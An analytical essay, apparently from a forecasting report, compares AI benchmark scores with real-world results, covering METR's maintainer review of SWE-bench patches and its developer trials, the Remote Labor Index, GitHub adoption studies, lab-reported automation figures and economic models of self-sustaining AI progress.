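A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still misjudge what AI systems will be able to do at work. Several research groups have therefore compared how AI performs on benchmarks and on real tasks. AI usually does worse on the real tasks, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is changing.

Suppose AI agents score 60% on a coding benchmark and gain 20 points a year, while they succeed at 36% of real coding jobs. If they also gain 20 points a year on real jobs, the two differ only by a level gap of 24 points, and agents reach each success rate on real jobs 1.2 years after they reach it on the benchmark. If they gain only 10.4 points a year on real jobs, they also have a trend gap, and the delay grows with each higher success rate.

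| Success rate | Years until the benchmark score reaches it | Years for real jobs, same pace | Years for real jobs, slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

If performance on real work trails the benchmark by a constant 1.2 years (a level gap), a forecaster can still extrapolate the benchmark and add 1.2 years to each date. That correction fails if the two improve at different rates (a trend gap), because the error then grows with the length of the forecast.

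### What maintainers would accept

The gap of 24 points and the difference in pace of 9.6 points a year are close to what METR found when it studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether the patch fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer of the code also has to agree to merge it.

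In March 2026 METR reported on a review by four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They examined 296 patches for 95 of the problems, written by AI agents using five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether good work was failing the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but ignore missing tests, an exception that favoured the agents.

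Reviewers also disagree with one another, so METR measured how often they reject good patches by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic score was still 24.2 points higher than the acceptance rate on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Based on METR's counts of passing patches, the average automatic score was about 56%, so the adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%. The acceptance rate was well below the automatic score in all three projects, so the difference in level is fairly well established.

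The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR's calculation leaves out uncertainty about the human baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points.

### Why the slower trend is weak evidence

The adjusted acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR reasonably calls this finding "shakier". The standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend lines are based on five models. If METR includes only models that held the record when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

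The results also differed between projects. For Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, acceptance rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. For scikit-learn, a machine learning library, acceptance rose 12.1 points a year faster than the automatic score, though that estimate is too noisy to show that the gap was closing.

Even if the difference of 9.6 points a year is real, it does not show that the agents' passing patches were getting worse. The automatic score rose by about 28 points a year, judging by METR's counts and the models' release dates. If the maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches, about 57% after adjustment, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 16 points a year. That is 12 points a year slower than the automatic score, a larger difference than the 9.6 points METR found.

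If maintainers accept a constant 57% of passing patches, the gap in points between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate grows as the score rises, and a perfect score corresponds to an acceptance rate of only 57%. On a scale without a maximum, a constant percentage discount only delays reaching a given level. For example, halving an agent's time horizon sets it back by one doubling.

METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments from the maintainers, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems.

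The reasons for rejection also show progress that the acceptance rate does not capture. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches passed the tests and were only badly written, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

METR's result applies to small repairs. The human-written patches averaged about 17 lines. Reviewers have more to object to in larger changes, and METR's comparison doesn't show how many of them reviewers would accept.

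### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Besides passing patches that maintainers would reject, tests can fail patches that work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions, for instance by requiring details the problem description doesn't mention.

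That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every fair problem and no others would score about 84%. The survey's forecast for 2025 and the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues were both a few points higher, so faults in the test may have caused part of their error.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original patch can pass a faulty test that a capable programmer would fail. Scores well above 84% would therefore be a reason to suspect memorization.

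These errors can distort the trend in scores as well as their level. Faulty tests flatten the curve near the top, so progress appears to slow when it may not have. Memorized answers make progress appear faster than it is if newer models have seen more of the problems.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches than OpenAI's audit might suggest. Its 31 failing patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. However, OpenAI chose problems that models often failed and looked for tests that reject correct solutions. METR asked maintainers whether they would merge each patch, and they could turn down one that worked but was badly written.

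### Developers with and without AI

People who use AI at work can correct its mistakes, so a trial of their speed measures something different from how often agents succeed alone. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers, who numbered 16 according to Fortune, worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

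The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Developers' own impressions are therefore poor evidence of how AI affects their speed.

The best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR suggests that its maintainer review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes, and it takes r minutes to instruct an AI system and check its work. If the work is usable with probability p and the developer otherwise starts again,

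expected time with AI = r + (1 − p) × T

Let p be the share of AI patches that are usable, r the time spent instructing the AI and checking its patch, and T the time the task takes without AI. If developers discard unusable patches and do the task by hand, AI saves time on average only if p is greater than r/T. For an hour-long task with 15 minutes of instructing and checking, the break-even point is 25%. If half the patches are usable, the expected time is 45 minutes. If a fifth are usable, it is 63 minutes, which is longer than working without AI. Developers can also repair a poor patch instead of discarding it, so this calculation is only rough, but it shows how AI could do well on a benchmark and still slow people down.

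METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. A 4% reduction corresponds to a coding uplift of about 1.04, which Kokotajlo used as an approximate lower bound.

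These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on half of her tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without it. AI saves her 30% overall, but if she submits only the tasks on which it helps less, the trial will measure 10%.

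Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had prohibited AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours difficult to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

The first trial is good evidence of a gap in early 2025 between AI's success on benchmarks and its usefulness to experienced developers. The trend since then is less clear. For the returning developers, the estimate changed from 19% slower to 18% faster, and METR thinks AI probably helps developers more now than it did then. But the confidence intervals overlap, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A trend line drawn through the two results would reflect changes in who took part and what they submitted, as well as changes in AI.

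A randomised trial in a biology laboratory had a similar aim. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models from mid-2025. The novices with access to the models did not do significantly better.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the broadest comparison with paid work outside programming. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying samples of past work from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and any files the client had supplied. The 240 projects include architecture, video editing, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken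 over 100 hours.

An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as a human professional and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that AI could satisfy every item and still produce work below a professional standard.

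When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The RLI reports that 45.6% of failed projects had poor-quality work and 35.7% were incomplete. Others had corrupt files or inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Agreement is more informative when the systems pass a larger share of projects.

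The automation rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, or 99 projects. The rise from six projects to 99 is too large to be due to chance in which projects were chosen.

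A better model is only part of the explanation, because the set-up also changed. The most an agent could spend on a project rose from $30 in 2025 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5 by July 2026. By then, agents could also use more than 30 professional applications, and a separate AI critic reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says that the critic improved results, but its report doesn't separate the effect of the new set-up from that of the new models. The new set-up gives a better measure of what AI can do, but estimates of how fast models are improving have to allow for the change.

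The latest result also depends on a single model, Fable 5.2. The runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, about half as much. It is too early to know whether other developers' models will soon catch up.

The Center for AI Safety now says that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That doubling time accurately describes the past year, but Welingelichte Kringen points out that a percentage can't keep doubling. Another three months at that rate would take the score to 83%, and the next doubling would take it past 100%. If the odds of success keep growing at their average rate instead, the score will be about 61% in February 2027 and 78% in May. Both growth patterns fit the first and latest scores equally well.

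### Why longer projects weren't harder

METR's time horizons assume that AI succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the freelance projects and found that AI did not succeed less often at those that took people longer. AI failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it. It could finish some digital art and coding in minutes, although people would have needed hours.

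A forecaster therefore can't convert a time horizon in software into a share of remote work. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon has not automated every freelance project under twelve hours, and it doesn't need a 100-hour horizon to complete a project that took someone 100 hours.

### GDPval and the difference a whole project makes

In 2025, AI looked much more capable on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, than on the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues describe AI as near human parity on GDPval's tasks, but the best agent completed 2.5% of their RLI projects. In both tests, people compare AI's work with a professional's, so using a human standard doesn't explain the difference.

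One explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Many GDPval tasks, such as writing, searching the web and administration, are common across professions, and language models do relatively well at them. Much of the RLI is design, animation and 3D modelling, where an agent has to operate specialist software and notice whether the result looks right.

The RLI's projects also have more parts that must all be good enough. Suppose a project has five necessary parts, and AI does each one acceptably 48% of the time. If failures at different parts are unrelated, AI completes only 2.5% of projects, even though it would score close to even with professionals on a test of the separate parts. If AI improves to 84% on each part, it completes about 42% of projects.

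These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the parts separately. But they show that AI can be near parity on GDPval while failing almost all of the RLI. They also show how the RLI could have misled a pessimist. A score of 2.5% in October 2025 looked like evidence that AI was very far from doing freelance projects, but thirteen months later the best model completed two-fifths of them. Mazeika and colleagues had an early sign of this, because newer models beat older ones in direct comparisons even though nearly all their work was unacceptable.

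Those comparisons use Elo ratings, which indicate how close a model is to human performance only if the competitors include people. The RLI fixes its human professionals at 1,000, but 1,000 has no particular meaning on the scale of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's (2026) version of the other benchmark. Claude Fable 5 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1,932 in June, and the following month it failed more than five in six RLI projects.

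Both tests leave a good deal of work untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI's Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the RLI to go with greater usefulness. But they think Burnham's point about GDPval, that success at self-contained assignments does not imply the automation of whole jobs, also applies to the RLI. For instance, the RLI excludes projects that require talking to a client, so it can't test whether an agent would discover that the client had asked for the wrong thing.

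### A widening gap between AI and human judges

The clearest trend gap in these studies came from an AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built because human evaluators are slow and expensive. The judge opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human evaluators, then tried it on two newer models.

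| Models | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center had designed the AI judge's pass rates to match those of human evaluators on the older models, but the judge was two to three times too generous to the newer ones. Human evaluators found that the pass rate rose by five points between the older models and Opus 4.8, while the judge's figures implied a rise of almost 16. Anyone who extrapolated from the judge's scores would have expected freelance work to be automated far too early.

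The judge failed partly because evaluating these projects requires the same skills as doing them. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to detect this.

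The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could help a company choose between models, but its scores are unsuitable for estimating when most projects will pass. The Center's experience suggests that a progress measure needs to be checked against real work more than once. The judge would have looked accurate in a check on the older models, and its error appeared only in a later check on new models.

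### Research tasks and the judgement of researchers

Epoch AI has tested AI on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

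An average score of 65% is compatible with that failure, because one serious mistake can make a report unusable even if it meets most of the requirements. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI could take over.

That February, an Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. Comparing his test with the October score can't show how fast AI improved, because Epoch expanded the tasks and the scoring in between.

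In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to automating AI research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

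This is evidence against the sufficiency premise for AI research, since the agents could do what coding benchmarks measure and still not produce an acceptable paper. But the sample is very small. Agents that produced acceptable papers half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The original authors may also have been hard to satisfy, because they already had their own answer to each question and might have marked down a different approach.

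Two papers at a single date can't show whether AI is getting better at research more slowly than at engineering. To find out, someone would have to give successive models new unpublished questions and have researchers judge the resulting papers by the same standard each time. If the acceptance rate rose as fast as coding scores, forecasters could keep the coding trend and add a delay. If coding scores rose while researchers still rejected nearly every paper, forecasters couldn't use the coding trend to estimate when research will be automated.

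## Records of what AI has changed in firms and laboratories

Records of ordinary work show whether speeding up one part of the work leads to more finished products. Software has the best records, because programmers leave a record at every stage. They save related changes as a "commit", open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to accept one or more commits, and occasionally publish a "release" for other people to install.

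### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, as they took up three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take an assignment and return with a pull request. The method has four steps:

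1. Find the date when each developer first used a tool, from Microsoft's records or from traces on GitHub.
2. Match the developer with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a match from the same year might be using AI privately.
3. Express weekly output as a percentage of each developer's own earlier average, and subtract the change in the match's output.
4. Average the difference over weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

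| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These totals are sums of effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated partly on different developers, not direct observations. The total for releases does not include a separate estimate for autonomous agents, whose contribution was hard to isolate.

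The percentages are also averages of individual changes, so they don't show how much total output grew. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but the total rises by about 11%. Less active developers did have larger percentage gains. With supervised agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more.

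People may also take up a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI. Their commits were 23% higher after the same period. A bias of that size would explain only part of the 109% gain from supervised agents.

The shrinking gains fit a weak-link model, in which each stage combines output from the stage before with human work such as reviewing and testing. Demirer and colleagues fitted a CES formula to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of 0.25. With their values, if output at one stage grows by a factor of g, output at the next grows by a factor of

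(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage including files, gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. The formula predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, so autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain possible from faster writing alone. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice this ceiling, so they must have helped with later stages too. The formula has only two adjustable numbers and is based on one tool, so the exact ceiling deserves little weight.

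Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any marketplace studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the extra apps did not benefit users by matching their tastes better. If launches doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. People also have limited time for apps, so total use can stay flat even when the apps improve. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that new apps may simply struggle to get noticed.

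### A firm that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

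One study used records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's part in this, the study compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use.

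The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The simplest comparison gives an average gain of 42% over the whole period. Two methods that compare new users only with colleagues who had not yet started give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers probably weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. They also worked only about one more day a month. The extra code was therefore probably real work, though the records don't show what it achieved for customers.

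Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled company-wide, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented less and approved more without comment. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against problems that take years to appear.

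The doubling of merged work at the firm is compatible with a rise of only 30% in releases on GitHub, because pull requests come in the middle of the process. The two studies roughly agree on pull requests, with a total gain of 148% on GitHub and a rise of 109% at the firm. He and colleagues did not measure releases or customers' use of the software. If the GitHub pattern holds at the firm, both will have risen much less than pull requests did.

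### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the report, puts the share at less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also reports that code output per person rose eightfold. The table lists these figures alongside later ones.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Who measured it |
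|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | under 5%, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| OpenAI researchers' median daily spending on AI | near $0, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Pace of Anthropic's capability index | pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace, reported in November 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

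The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. With Claude writing 80%, total output could be unchanged, if Claude only replaces code that engineers would have written, or five times as large, if engineers still write as much by hand as before. The eightfold rise in output per person rules out the first case, but it counts lines of code, and gains are largest at the code-writing stage. On GitHub, supervised agents also increased lines of code about eightfold, while releases rose by 20%.

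The share of research that Claude leads under human supervision is closer to the target of automated AI research, but it can rise without people doing less. If people continue to lead 100 projects and Claude starts 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the total.

Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's later figure of 1.9 doesn't contradict this, because it covers every cause of faster progress, including more computing power.

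OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Since this counts only successes, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. If they succeeded at 60%, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help.

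Willison (2026) describes the OpenAI spending chart behind the table's third row. Spending stayed around $150 a day from June into July, then climbed steeply. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find agents useful, but it measures their spending rather than their output. At the firm He et al. studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

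In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat during 2026. If he is right, general capability scores rose without a matching gain in research. But a flat success rate can hide progress if researchers give better models harder tasks. If an agent completes half of its two-hour tasks one month and half of its four-hour tasks the next, it has improved, but its success rate hasn't changed. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving each new model the same unpublished tasks and reporting how much help it needed.

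### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others use the term only for full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no researchers or computing power.

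Their calculation uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. In simplified form, acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1

- a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1.
- b is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
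- c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5.

So acceleration is self-sustaining only if b exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues use the speed-ups that engineers report to estimate that b has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives 0.59, which is below the required 1, though they think b has been rising.

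Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. With a product of 0.59, each improvement leads to another 0.59 times as large, which leads to another in the same ratio, and so on. Together, they add up to 1 / (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times the original improvement.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. They also mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is growing faster than they assume. Faster growth in efficiency and faster growth in effort would move the threshold in opposite directions.

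| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

The estimate of 9% exceeds the threshold in the second row. But it relies on engineers' own impressions, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If the true gain per point is 4.5%, none of the three cases meets the condition.

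In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models similar feedback and shows that it can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. Rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification, such as when companies buy more chips.

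### Why finished output has lagged

One explanation is that AI still can't do some of the work that finished products require. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Results from the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which METR used to compare agents with people, fit this comparison. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that six AI models made only small contributions when they started from a late, highly optimised version. But people also find it difficult to make improvements at that stage, and most of their ideas fail.

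The GitHub data provides better evidence that model ability matters. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits shrank and levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Early autocomplete users, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues infer that better models mattered more than practice. At the single firm, output grew with accumulated use, but He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a month with no model release, they found as large an effect as for the real releases.

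Slow adoption could hold back output across the economy. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on simulated work in nine occupations and found that it could do more than people used AI for in recorded conversations. But the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, while the conversations involved older models, including GPT-3.5. Kimi K2.5 also wrote the tasks and simulated the tools and the user. Slow adoption can't explain the GitHub shortfall, however, because all the developers in the treated group had adopted AI.

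They may still have worked in projects organised around human programmers. He and colleagues point out that computers raised productivity between the 1970s and 1990s only alongside new skills and reorganised work. Their firm is an example of how such a change might begin. It handled three times as many pull requests, partly by moving review to AI. Reorganisation may not be enough for older software, though. AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only 12% in those created before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

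Measures of finished output may also lag behind the work. On GitHub, the gain in releases grew gradually after developers adopted supervised agents, and the study followed the developers for only 30 weeks. The delay may be longer at laboratories, where an idea found this year may not appear in a model until one is trained next year.

These explanations predict different things for the next two years, to late 2028.

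| Explanation | Software | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Releases rise soon after better models arrive, even in teams that change nothing else | AI leads more projects, but people keep making the decisions it handles badly |
| Slow adoption | Total output rises as more people use AI, while current heavy users gain little | Research speeds up as the remaining staff and teams adopt agents |
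| Unchanged organisation | Firms with the same models diverge, and those that redesign reviewing and testing release more | Research speeds up after laboratories change how they approve and run experiments |
| Lagging measures | Developers who adopted agents in 2025 release more, even without new tools | Research done in 2026 makes models improve faster in 2027 and 2028 |

Of the possible explanations for the shortfall, missing ability most clearly implies that automated AI research is further off. If the shortfall comes mainly from organisation or delay, AI may already have more of the necessary abilities than finished output suggests, and a forecast based on releases would put the target too far away. Demirer and colleagues could begin to separate these explanations by following their 2025 adopters for another two years and recording when each changed models or working practices.
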